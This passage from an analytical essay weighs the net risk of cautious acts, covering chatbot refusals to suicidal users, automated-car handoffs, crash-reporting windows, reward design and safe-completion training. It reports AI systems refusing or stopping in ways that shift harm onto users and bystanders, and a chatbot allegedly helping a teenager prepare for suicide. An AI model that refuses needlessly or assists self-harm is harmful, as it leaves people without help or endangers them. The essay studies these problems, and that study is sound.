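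It appeared 221 times to 36 people, who opened and submitted it 87% of the time, although they often left before the end. In surveys an hour later, nobody reported using a crisis service. The most common reasons for not using one were that they didn't think it would help (46% of the surveys) and that they had handled things on their own (42%). Twenty-five of the study's 74 participants had called a crisis line before, and they rated its helpfulness 1.12 out of 5 on average.

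With so few people, the count could be zero even if the true rate were around 8%. Coppersmith and colleagues also cite a much larger trial in which a similar tool was associated with a 23% increase in the use of crisis services. So referrals can work, but a developer can't assume that a person who sees a helpline number will call it. Many people are reluctant even after they have found a helpline's website. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, report that about 3,800 people a month take the Dutch helpline's online test for suicidal thoughts. Seventy percent score high, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

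People may act on referrals from human counselors more often. In *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking*, 120 of 247 young people in the follow-up sample said they had contacted the person or service their counselor recommended, often a therapist, school staff member or parent. This figure can't show whether the difference is due to the human counselor, the person or service recommended, or who was in the sample.

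Even people who are willing to seek help may find nobody available. Crisis lines are usually open all or most of the day, but chatbots also tell people to see a professional, who may be harder to reach. About a third of the people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed had no professional or peer they could reach at the time, including some with a regular therapist. The charity Samaritans (2026) reports that more than half a million people in the UK who were referred for publicly funded talking therapies in 2025 never reached the top of the waiting list.

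The service may also be wrong for the person. One woman told Tang and colleagues that she avoided 988, the US crisis line, because it had checked her location before and she feared a visit from the police. US crisis lines may trace a caller or involve the police when they believe the danger is imminent. That could save a life, but it is a serious deterrent for someone who only wants to talk.

OpenAI does not share ChatGPT conversations with crisis lines. This protects privacy, but the caller has to explain everything again to the counselor. ChatGPT also has a feature for contacting someone the user trusts. Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that setting it up may be difficult for a person in crisis.

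A crisis line number is still worth including in a refusal. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts* reviews nine studies of telephone crisis lines, all of which found less suicidal distress after the call. People who choose to call may be the ones most likely to benefit, and some would have felt better with time anyway. Even so, the main weakness of a hotline referral seems to be that people don't call.

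### When the chatbot keeps talking

Long conversations have also preceded deaths. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a woman who exchanged nearly 1,800 pages of messages with the chatbot over months. Her family discovered them only after she died. Morrin describes a 16-year-old who died after more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT allegedly ended up helping him prepare. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. These cases can't show how often prolonged engagement causes harm, just as angry posts can't show how often refusals do. But they are a strong reason not to treat an uninterrupted conversation as the safe alternative to refusal.

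A sympathetic tone also doesn't make a chatbot safe. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) compared companion apps, which people use for friendship or romance, with general chatbots. When simulated users expressed suicidal thoughts, the companion apps listened without judgment an average of 6.83 times per trial, but their crisis-referral coverage was 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for the general chatbots. Some of the apps that listened warmly also gave harmful help.

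General models can have a similar problem. Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them in *Please Reach Out* and found that they referred people to human help much less often when told to play a fictional character.

Zuromski and colleagues warn of a subtler risk, that a comforting chatbot may convince young people they are getting enough help and so delay looking for better help. The professionals in the interviews mostly supported referrals for similar reasons. One argued that nobody knows how a distressed person will interpret a chatbot's words, so deferring to a human is best. Another agreed that a crisis number alone can feel as if the AI is "hanging up on them".

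### How often does a refusal raise the danger?

Interviews are good at revealing harms that nobody thought to test for. Few benchmark designers would have guessed that a user might prefer a blunt refusal to a gentle one, or that advice to take a walk could upset someone. One credible account is enough to show that such a reaction occurs.

Of the 32 users interviewed, 13 had met a refusal, but the participants volunteered, so we can't use that figure to estimate the share among all users. People who shrugged off a refusal and phoned a friend have little reason to join a study about it. The bias can also run the other way, because researchers can't interview anyone who died.

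There is also no comparison group. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 people in distress get worse in the day after a refusal. If 200 of 1,000 similar people would also have got worse after a full conversation, refusing made no difference to the total. If only 100 would have, refusing harmed 100 more people, and if 300 would have, it spared 100. The 200 people could give the same sincere interviews in all three cases.

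## How to measure net risk

Data on refusals usually can't show how people would have fared with an answer. Crash data often lack a similar comparison, and a company's choice of which crashes to count can by itself make a harmful system look safe.

In a hypothetical fleet of cars with Level 2 driver assistance, drivers switch the system on during ten million trips, and 100 crashes happen between switching it on and the end of the trip. If the same people had driven the same cars by hand over the same stretches of road, there would have been 90 crashes.

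The system is still on at impact in 40 of the 100 crashes. It turns off less than 5 seconds before impact in 30, between 5 and 30 seconds before in 15, and more than 30 seconds before in the other 15. In one crash from that last group, a drowsy driver takes over after an hour of hardly driving and drifts off the road two minutes later. In another, a car stops in its lane because its driver doesn't respond, and somebody swerves around it and hits a cyclist.

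| Which crashes count | Crashes | Compared with 90 by hand |
|---|---|---|
| System on at impact | 40 | 56% fewer |
| System on within 5 seconds of impact | 70 | 22% fewer |
| System on within 30 seconds of impact | 85 | 6% fewer |
| Every crash after the driver switched it on | 100 | 11% more |

The three narrower counts make the system look safer because they compare some of its crashes with all of the crashes under manual driving. Only the full count shows that the system caused ten more crashes.

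A longer window also includes crashes that have nothing to do with the system. A driver might switch it off to leave the highway, stop at a traffic light 20 seconds later and get hit from behind. The comparison with hand driving accounts for such crashes, because the driver would have stopped at the same light anyway. And if hand driving would have led to 130 crashes instead of 90, the system prevented 30, even though a 30-second rule still attributes 85 to it. So a regulator can use a window to choose which crashes to investigate, but not to measure net risk. A window of this length would also have missed Air France 447, which hit the sea more than four minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

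### The 30-second rule

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes of cars with Level 2 or higher automation. Under the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash can qualify if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash began. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts.

The order also requires a company to report a crash between other road users if its car contributed to it, or allegedly did, for instance by braking. This includes a crash in which a driver swerves around the company's stopped car and hits a cyclist. But the company can only report a crash it hears about, and the swerving driver may not know whose car it was.

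The current version took effect on 16 June 2025 and requires less reporting than the previous one. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the agency often didn't follow up for several days anyway. A Level 2 crash now qualifies only if it involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user, so a vehicle needing a tow is no longer enough. For cars with higher automation, companies can leave out a minor crash with damage of up to $1,000 if another vehicle hit theirs.

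NHTSA added the $1,000 threshold partly to filter out cases in which somebody hit a stationary automated car, because it found that such minor bumps rarely helped its investigations. That is a fair reason for an agency looking for defects, but anyone studying whether needless stops endanger the driver behind would want to count those crashes.

The order did not change in 2026. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, asked NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 reports and to cut the window from 30 seconds to five, as in a UN regulation on driver assistance. It argued that companies have to check every crash they hear of, and that about half of new cars now offer Level 2 steering and speed control. NHTSA rejected both requests in May in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). It kept the 30-second window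 to allow for handoff time and "mode confusion", when a driver doesn't know whether the system is on. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and has invited research on how long the window should be.

*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) summarizes NHTSA data on 1,437 crashes of light vehicles with Level 4 or 5 systems, all of which had been on within the 30 seconds before impact. The system was off by the moment of impact in 39% of the 2021 crashes but only 4% of those in the first half of 2025. Most of the later crashes involved cars with no safety driver, so there was nobody on board to hand over to. Among cars with a safety driver, the share, estimated from rounded percentages, was about 40% in both years and no lower than about a quarter in between. Counting only systems that were on at impact would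 have missed every crash in which the system was already off.

The missing crashes may also differ in kind. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated car hit the other vehicle in 8 of the 24 cases where the safety driver had deliberately switched the system off, compared with 9 of the 272 where the system was on. The drivers may have taken over because a crash was already likely, or they may have swerved. The numbers are small, but counting only crashes with the system on at impact would leave out about half of the sideswipes in which the automated car hit the other vehicle.

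### Tesla's five-second window

Tesla publishes crash rates for its Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It counts a crash against FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. According to Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Tesla says this window allows for the time drivers need to recognize a hazard and take control.

Koopman objects that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger. Average takeover times in simulators are well below that, but they only cover the time until the driver first steers or brakes. If FSD switches off, the driver takes the wheel four seconds later, and the car hits a barrier three seconds after that, the crash falls outside Tesla's five-second window. In a letter to NHTSA, Senators Markey and Blumenthal add that dangerous driving by the software can force a driver to take over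 just before a crash (Office of Senator Markey (2026)).

Nobody outside Tesla can tell how many crashes the shorter window excludes, because the company redacts details from the reports it files with NHTSA. The number may be small. In the emergency-vehicle crashes that NHTSA investigated, Autopilot had stopped less than a second before impact on average, so a five-second window would have included most of them.

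The choice of comparison probably matters more. Tesla reported 8.9 million highway miles per major collision with FSD, 5.9 times the estimated US average of 1.5 million. But the average American car is over 12 years old and lacks many modern safety features. Manually driven Teslas with those features went 5 million miles between major collisions, which reduces FSD's advantage to 1.8 times by Koopman's calculation.

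For its own cars, Tesla also counted crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, while its US average included any crash after which a vehicle needed towing. Carrier Management (2026) reported that 10 of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's methods for Reuters considered the statistics misleading marketing. Some of the worst crashes may be missing, since a car that loses its communications equipment in a crash can't send Tesla data.

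Tesla replies that the most direct comparison is within its own fleet. Its *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European regulators, reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in hand-driven Teslas with the same kind of safety features, depending on the type of road. This is a much better comparison, and the difference is large. But Tesla acknowledges that it doesn't adjust for weather, traffic, time of day or how complicated the driving was, and calls the results "observational associations".

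Drivers often switch FSD off when the driving gets difficult, as researchers pointed out in the Reuters investigation (TechSpot), so the miles driven with FSD are easier than those driven by hand. A crash ten seconds after a handoff could distort the comparison in two ways, because it is left out of FSD's total and, if Tesla treats it as ordinary hand driving, makes hand driving look worse.

### A lesson from medical trials

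Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients stop taking a drug. Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 people to a new drug that has no effect and 1,000 to usual care, and 85 people die in each group. In the drug group, 100 people stop taking the drug because they are getting worse, and they account for 40 of that group's 85 deaths.

An *intention-to-treat* analysis keeps everyone in the group to which the trial assigned them, whatever they did afterwards. Analyzed this way, the death rate is 8.5% in both groups. If the researchers make the mistake of sorting people by whether they kept taking the drug, it looks excellent, because 5% of those who kept taking it died (45 of 900), compared with 11% of those who weren't taking it (125 of 1,100).

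A handoff is like stopping the drug, because both tend to happen when things are going badly. The same remedy works for any cautious act and has five steps.

1. **Fix the population before the cautious act.** For a car, this could be every trip on which the driver switched the system on. Every car that has the feature is better still, because drivers choose when to use it.
2. **Follow the outcome past the handoff.** For a takeover, this might mean to the end of the trip. For a robotaxi blocking a street, it means until the street is clear and any ambulance has reached its patient.
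3. **Include third parties.** The count needs the driver behind and the cyclist hit by a swerving car, even if the automated car has no scratch on it.
4. **Choose a realistic alternative.** If the owner would otherwise drive the same new car by hand, then that is the comparison, and the average car on the road is not.
5. **Report who bears the harm.** Separate totals for occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers will show a risk transfer that a single total hides.

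Even with a complete crash count, the choice of what to compare a system with can hide its danger. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars with a death rate 10% below that of comparable human driving. The improvement comes entirely from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The driving software makes the cars more dangerous than if their owners drove them by hand, but not by enough to cancel the benefit of the braking. Koopman and Widen call this a *risk subsidy*. They cite an analysis by Noah Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off, after adjustments. These users still did much better than the average US vehicle.

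A carmaker could approximate a real trial by releasing a new feature to a random half of its cars three months early, then comparing all crashes in the two halves, whether or not the feature was on. Even if drivers used the feature only on easy roads, this wouldn't bias the result, because both halves would contain the same mix of drivers and roads.

The main drawback is that the trial would need a very large fleet. If drivers use the feature for a tenth of their miles and it halves the risk on those miles, total crashes fall by only about 5%. With 1,000 crashes in each half of the trial, chance alone would often produce a difference of that size. Deaths are rarer, at about one per 74 million miles in the United States by Koopman and Widen's figure, so a trial could detect an effect on injuries long before it could detect one on deaths.

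### Following a refusal

For a language model, researchers define the population as everyone who sends a certain kind of request, before the model decides whether to answer. They then track what each person did next, how long any refusal delayed them in getting help, and how much misuse refusals prevented.

It is easy to overcount the misuse that refusals prevent, because a refusal prevents misuse only if the person doesn't get the same help elsewhere. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 people who ask about a dangerous chemical, five of whom want to hurt somebody. The numbers below are invented, and they show harm in arbitrary units, compared with answering everyone.

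| What the person does after the refusal | People | Change in harm for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate user finds the answer elsewhere within minutes | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| Legitimate user gets help a day late | 200 | +0.05 | +10 |
| Legitimate user gives up | 95 | +0.2 | +19 |
| Attacker finds the answer elsewhere | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker gives up | 2 | −10 | −20 |

The refusals add 9 units of harm overall. A developer who assumed that they stopped all five attackers would count 50 units of harm prevented and conclude that the refusals reduced harm by 21 units. Assuming instead that all 995 legitimate users went without help would greatly overstate the harm.

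Filling in such a table with real data would be hard. A developer can see whether someone rephrases the question or clicks on a hotline link, but not whether they ask another model or phone a friend. It could invite a sample of users to answer a short survey the next day. The people who fared worst might be the least likely to reply, so the developer would have to report how many people didn't reply. Attackers won't fill in a survey, so the best available evidence about them may come from testers who try to get the same help from other models and search engines and record how long it takes.

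Random assignment would solve the comparison problem but isn't always acceptable. A developer should not refuse suicidal people at random, but it could randomly assign users one of two responses that clinicians consider equally safe, or one of two thresholds for refusing borderline questions about household chemicals. It should then track outcomes for everyone who asked, including the people who got an answer, because a lower threshold changes who gets refused as well as how many.

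### California's replacement metrics

California's new rules for autonomous vehicles come closer to measuring displaced risk than the disengagement counts they replaced, which mixed dangerous failures with harmless precautions. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced their adoption on 28 April, with some provisions taking effect later. Companies must report immobilizations, hard braking, system failures and miles driven, as well as crashes.

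According to the California State Assembly, for each immobilization a company must report the speed limit, the minutes until a person drove the car away, and what the company tried before that. It must also report whether the car was on rail tracks, whether it was in the way of emergency crews, and whether other cars from the same company were stuck at the same time. Reports of cars stuck at the same time could reveal fleet-wide failures that don't show up in averages over millions of miles.

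The definition is narrow, though. A car that blocks an intersection for ten minutes while waiting for advice, then drives off by itself, doesn't seem to qualify, because nobody has to retrieve or drive it. Read literally, the rule might have captured only about 4% of Waymo's 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco blackout, since people had to move just 64 cars.

Under the rule, braking counts as a hard-braking event only if it cuts the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) and is harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. In a fairly typical complaint about a Tesla braking for nothing, the car loses 15 mph over two seconds, an average of only 3.4 metres per second squared. So the rule may miss much needless braking even where it applies, which is only in testing and on faster roads.

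The system-failure reports cover cases where a test driver took over because something malfunctioned or worked badly. They resemble the old disengagement reports but exclude purely precautionary takeovers.

| Displaced harm | What the new reports catch |
|---|---|
| A robotaxi blocks a lane until somebody drives it away | The stop, its length and whether it obstructed emergency crews |
| A robotaxi blocks a lane, gets remote advice and drives on | Apparently nothing, unless there is a crash |
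| A robotaxi brakes hard for no reason and the driver behind has to swerve | The braking, but only in testing and on faster roads |
| The swerving driver hits a cyclist | The crash, if the company hears about it |
| A test driver gets control too late but avoids a crash | The takeover, if a system failure caused it |
| A patient gets worse while an ambulance waits | The obstruction, if it was part of an immobilization, but not what happened to the patient |

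The biggest improvement would be to count every unplanned stop in a traffic lane that lasts longer than, say, two minutes, however it ends. Waymo could produce such a count for the blackout, so the data exist. Linking the reports to ambulance records would be harder because of patient privacy, but a city could do it without publishing individual cases.

Federal data have larger gaps. Markey and Blumenthal want NHTSA to collect mileage and to require reports of unplanned stops and interference with emergency crews. NHTSA has declined to add mileage for now. It describes the order as an early-warning system for defects and says it can request mileage during an investigation. This lets NHTSA investigate a suspicious pattern of crashes, but without mileage the public can't use the reports to tell whether one system is safer than another, or safer than a human driver.

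### Can a lower total still be unacceptable?

Even a perfect measure of net risk might not settle whether a system is safe enough. The usual standard for automated cars is *positive risk balance*, which requires them to cause no more harm than human drivers would. A German government ethics commission made this standard influential in 2017 by concluding that the state should not license automated driving unless it was expected to reduce harm.

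Koopman and Widen object to relying on this standard alone, partly because of who could get hurt. They imagine that automated cars halve road deaths, but that every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They are also concerned about negligence, meaning driving without the care a reasonable person would take. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining one happens because an automated car rolled through a stop sign. A person who killed somebody that way could not use years of careful driving as a defense.

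Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that a single score lets safety gains for one group offset added risk to another. Adjusting the weights doesn't help, he argues, because a company could still make up for running red lights by protecting its passengers better. He would set a minimum standard for each concern, including total harm, risk to each group of road users, obedience to traffic law and careful driving, and reject any system that fails one of them, however well it does on the rest.

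Supporters of positive risk balance can best reply to Koopman with his own numbers. He imagines automated cars cutting US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but with every victim a child hit on a school crossing by a speeding car that ran a red light. If regulators banned the cars for that reason, 30,000 more people would die each year. Their deaths would matter as much as the children's, although nobody could ever identify which of the 40,000 would have lived. People notice a pattern of similar deaths much more easily than deaths that didn't happen, so a rule based on public reaction will tend to undervalue the lives saved.

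This reply is strong when a ban is the only alternative, which is rare. Regulators could order the company to make its cars stop at red lights, or keep them away from schools until they do, and most of the 30,000 people would still live. When a company can fix a dangerous pattern at reasonable cost, minimizing total harm also requires fixing it. The two views conflict only when the fix would take years or remove most of the benefit. In those cases, following Koopman's rule would lead to many more deaths, and he doesn't say how many he would accept.

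So far the conflict is mostly hypothetical, at least for Waymo, whose figures show large reductions in crashes for pedestrians and cyclists as well as overall. Interference with emergency crews is a more realistic example. Koopman and Widen report that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by San Francisco's fire department took place around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The area is also one of the busiest in the country for emergency calls, which may fully explain the number. But the call volume also makes it more likely that a fire engine blocked there is on its way to someone who needs it, and a city-wide total would not show this.

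### Blame after a handoff

Harm should be counted separately from blame, because a death is equally bad whoever caused it. If another driver runs a red light and hits a robotaxi, Koopman would ask whether the robotaxi detected the car in time and could have stopped. Knowing this can prevent another crash, whereas establishing that the other driver was at fault mostly determines who pays.

Blame affects what gets fixed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. One of her examples is the crash of Air France 447. If investigators stop at the pilots' mistakes,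 the airline has less reason to change its training, and the manufacturer has less reason to change how the autopilot hands control back to the pilots.

The person is sometimes at fault. The drunk driver in Philadelphia, who was probably using her phone, had plenty of control over whether to drink and whether to watch the road. The term fits better when somebody is given two seconds to solve a problem that the system had much longer to detect.

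In their work on liability, William Widen and Philip Koopman have argued for a grace period after a takeover request, during which the manufacturer remains responsible for the driving. This would give manufacturers a reason to warn drivers earlier and to keep steering and braking in the meantime. But any fixed period has the same weakness as a fixed counting window. If it lasts 10 seconds, the driver is responsible for a crash at 11 seconds, even if they are still working out which lane is open. A court could treat the period as a minimum and extend it when the situation is unusually confusing.

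The United Kingdom has written a similar protection into criminal law. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of *user-in-charge*, the person in the driving seat of a car that is driving itself. While the system is on, that person can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives, though they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. After a takeover request, the protection lasts until a set transition period ends. The car must be able to drive safely during that period and deal safely with a person who doesn't respond. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. The protection applies only in cars that the government has authorized as self-driving, so a Level 2 driver doesn't get it.

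Like the UN regulation on lane keeping, the Act gives more protection to drivers who are slow to take over than to those who act hastily. A driver who takes the wheel after two seconds is no longer a user-in-charge and becomes responsible for the driving, perhaps before they have understood the hazard. If they had sat still for the whole transition period, they would have stayed protected longer. If the protection lasted for the full period whether or not the driver had taken over, with an exception for reckless driving, drivers would have no legal reason to wait.

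## How to train and design for net risk

Developers often train software by reinforcement learning, in which the software tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and learns to prefer those that earn a higher score, called the reward. Each attempt is called an episode. If the episode ends as soon as the software stops or hands over control, nothing that happens afterwards can lower the score, so the software learns to stop whenever carrying on has any chance of going wrong.

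### Charging for what happens next

Let *D* be the expected harm while the software is in control. The simple reward is

R = −*D*

A corrected reward keeps counting until the hazard is over:

R = −(*D* + *P* + *O* + *kW*)

*P* is the harm to the passenger or user after the software stops, refuses or hands over, and *O* is the harm to everyone else after that point. *W* is the number of minutes people wait, and *k* is the harm per minute of waiting.

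Suppose a driverless taxi reaches a junction that its software can't interpret. The table gives invented figures for the expected harm from three actions.

| Action | *D* | *P* | *O* | *kW* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on slowly | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Stop in the lane and ask for help | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Pull over, then ask for help | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 2 |

The simple reward uses only the first column of figures, so the software learns to stop in the lane. With the corrected reward, stopping in the lane is the worst action and pulling over is the best.

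The corrected reward still favors stopping in the lane when that does the least harm. Suppose some of the taxi's sensors fail, so that driving on might cause 10 units of harm under the software's control and pulling over might cause 8. The totals for those two actions rise to 10 and 9.5, and stopping in the lane, still at 5, becomes the best choice.

A developer might try to prevent needless stops with less work, by keeping the simple reward and adding a bonus for getting through the junction without help. With working sensors and a bonus of 4, driving on scores +1, stopping scores 0 and pulling over scores −0.5. The taxi no longer blocks the lane, but it drives on when pulling over would have been safer.

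Even a corrected reward can fail if training discounts later harm too steeply. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, for instance by multiplying them by 0.99 for each step of delay. If the software makes ten decisions a second, harm one minute after a stop counts for about 0.2% of its real size. Delaying an ambulance would then hardly affect the taxi's training, so the developer should discount harm much more slowly or not at all.

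The simulator must account for what happens after the software hands over to a driver. The developer can simulate the driver until the car has passed the hazard, or end the episode at the handoff with a penalty equal to H(*s*, *t*) + T(*s*), the decision rule's estimate of the harm from a handoff in that situation with that much warning. Both methods depend on an accurate estimate of what real drivers do.

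### Learning to defer

Learning to defer puts the recipient's mistakes into the training directly. The model learns both to answer cases and to decide which ones to pass to an expert. If *r* is 1 when it passes a case on and 0 when it answers, the loss for each case is

loss = (1 − *r*) × [model is wrong] + *r* × [expert is wrong]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if false. Training minimizes the average loss over past cases for which the developer has both the correct answer and the expert's answer. The best policy is to pass a case to the expert when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. This loss penalizes a deferral only when the expert gets the case wrong, whereas Chow's rule applies a fixed penalty to every rejection.

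The standard version of learning to defer leaves out delay and treats all errors as equally serious. It also assumes that the expert performs equally well all day. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) cite a mammography study that casts doubt on this last assumption. The 197 radiologists in the study correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

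*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* relaxes the assumption that an expert's reliability stays constant by tracking how many cases the expert has already handled. The simulated expert improves briefly while warming up, then gets worse along an S-shaped curve. Deferring an easy case now can therefore make the expert less reliable on a hard one later. The program uses reinforcement learning to learn when to defer, and adjustable penalties keep the expert's share of the work within set limits.

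The table compares this method with the best of four earlier ones on four sets of images. The score is the combined accuracy of the human and AI, averaged over every division of the work from all-human to all-AI.

| Images | Best earlier method | Fatigue-aware method |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 71.0 | 74.0 |
| Colon tissue | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| Photos that evoke emotions | 63.3 | 64.4 |
| Mouse bone | 84.6 | 86.1 |

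On the everyday objects, the advantage was 4.2 points when the simulated expert tired quickly and 2.5 points when the expert stayed sharp.

No people worked with the system in any of these tests. The paper's "Real-world Human Studies" section applies a fatigue curve from an older experiment to the colon images. In that experiment, radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. The simulated experts are also as accurate on hard images as on easy ones. A real expert who received mainly hard cases would do worse, so the results may make deferral look better than it is.

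Mou and colleagues let the model learn from the expert's recent record. Their main version keeps a memory from case to case and receives the result of the last deferred case whose outcome is known. A simpler version, which learns a separate deferral rule for each position in the working session, did about equally well.

The researchers tested both versions on everyday photos, using accuracy curves from three real annotators. The version with a memory raised the team's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7% for an annotator whose accuracy fell sharply late in the session. The smallest gain for any of the three was 0.9 points. The second test used chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist who tired over each working day. On a standard measure of how well the team separated sick from healthy patients, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score rose from 0.792 to 0.836. But the researchers had exaggerated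 the radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so a hospital shouldn't expect a gain that large. In a third test, on abusive tweets, the gains were about 0.9 to 1.4 points.

The most convincing result in either paper comes from replaying the three annotators' actual answers to 200 photos each. Real people find some photos harder than others, which wasn't modeled in the simulations, but the gains were similar to the simulated ones, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. The 0.8-point gain could be due to chance.

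The expert's record mattered less than the design suggests. When the researchers withheld it, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points, so the model had mostly learned when in a session each expert tends to tire. That works for a radiologist who tires at predictable times but less well for one who slept badly. Even when one annotator's simulated accuracy suddenly dropped by 15 points, the record improved the team's accuracy by only about 0.6 points.

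The model also learns how well the expert is performing only from the cases it defers. If it stops sending X-rays to a tired radiologist, it can't detect that the radiologist's performance has improved after a lunch break. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check. A hospital would want to use low-risk cases for this, because each one goes to someone the model currently rates as less reliable. The researchers also warn that employers could use the records to monitor staff, and that experts must be able to override a model that takes cases away from them.

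### Giving each driver enough time

A car can similarly adapt the timing of its takeover requests to the driver. In *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang (2026) proposes a rule based on the Delft simulator experiment, which gave every driver seven seconds' warning. Under this rule, the warning time is the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer for dealing with the hazard. The buffer is 6.35 seconds if the predicted takeover time is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds otherwise. A driver predicted to need two seconds to take over gets 8.35 seconds of warning, and one predicted to need five gets 10.3.

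The buffers come from the drivers' own preferences. After each takeover, Liang asked how much more or less time they would have liked. The adaptive rule matched their answers better than a fixed seven-second warning, with a 13% smaller average error. But the drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds, so a longer fixed warning might also have matched their answers better than seven seconds did. Because nobody crashed in the experiment, it can't show whether the rule would prevent crashes.

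The rule also gives some slower drivers less warning than faster ones. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds of warning, while one at 3.1 seconds gets only 8.4. Liang also fitted a straight line to the drivers' preferences (6.14 seconds plus 0.86 times the takeover time), which avoids this problem and would be a better starting point.

Predicting the takeover time is also difficult. Liang's best model was wrong by an average of 0.88 seconds, and it relied partly on questionnaires that few car owners would fill in. Underestimating the takeover time can leave the driver too little time to steer, whereas overestimating it makes them wait a little longer. So the car should plan for a slow response, for instance by adding two seconds to the prediction. At 100 km/h, it would then have to detect the roadworks 56 metres earlier.

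Liang intends the rule for handoffs the car can plan, such as one before a motorway exit. If an obstacle appears suddenly, the car has no spare seconds to allocate and should brake or swerve by itself.

A system could also transfer control gradually, but averaging the two sets of steering commands can be dangerous. *Diffusion-SAFE* (Fan and Kennedy, 2025) points out that if the software steers left around an obstacle and the driver steers right, the average sends the car straight into it. The paper's system instead blends whole driving plans and pushes the result away from obstacles. It completed 93% of handovers in simulation and 87% with a real robotic race car. But these handovers went from a person to the software, so they don't show that a distracted driver could safely receive control this way.

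### Rewarding what a refusal offers

Training a language model to refuse can create the same fault as ending an episode early. If the reward depends only on whether the model refused when it should have, a bare refusal scores as well as one that helps the user with the underlying problem. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which it introduced with GPT-5 in 2025, scores the content of the response. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give each response a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and multiply them:

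*r* = *h* × *s*

OpenAI's announcement *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user could be planning a celebration or building a bomb. To use invented scores, suppose a full technical answer gets *h* = 1 for helpfulness and *s* = 0 for safety, a bare refusal gets *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, and a reply that withholds the figures but recommends safety standards and a licensed professional gets *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1. Multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the third reply. If the developers added the scores instead, the full answer would get 1.0, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1.

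Before this stage, the model learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational details, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives. OpenAI also changed the test in its policy on illicit behavior from whether the user seemed to want instructions to whether the response would make harm materially easier. The model should still refuse somebody who states a clear intention to cause harm.

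To test the method, the researchers trained two versions of a small reasoning model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared GPT-5 with an older model, o3, though these models also differ in many other ways. Human reviewers judged pairs of responses to 2,000 real prompts on illicit topics, and some of these prompts were harmless.

| Model | Responses judged safe | Judged more helpful than its rival |
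|---|---|---|
| Small model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Small model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3, refusal training | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5, safe completions | 90% | 56% |

The first two rows are the better evidence, and they show a large gain in helpfulness with no loss of safety. The failures also tended to be milder. On prompts related to dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses posed moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, the small model with safe completions became slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for illicit help, which the researchers attribute to low-severity failures.

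Helpfulness scores from an automated grader also rose, but the grader's scale defined a bare refusal as the lowest score, so a model that learned to add alternatives was almost certain to score higher. In the controlled comparison, scores rose most on malicious prompts, where helpfulness to the user matters least.

Neither the graders nor the reviewers could tell what the user did next. The reward penalizes unhelpful refusals but doesn't account for the harm that follows them.

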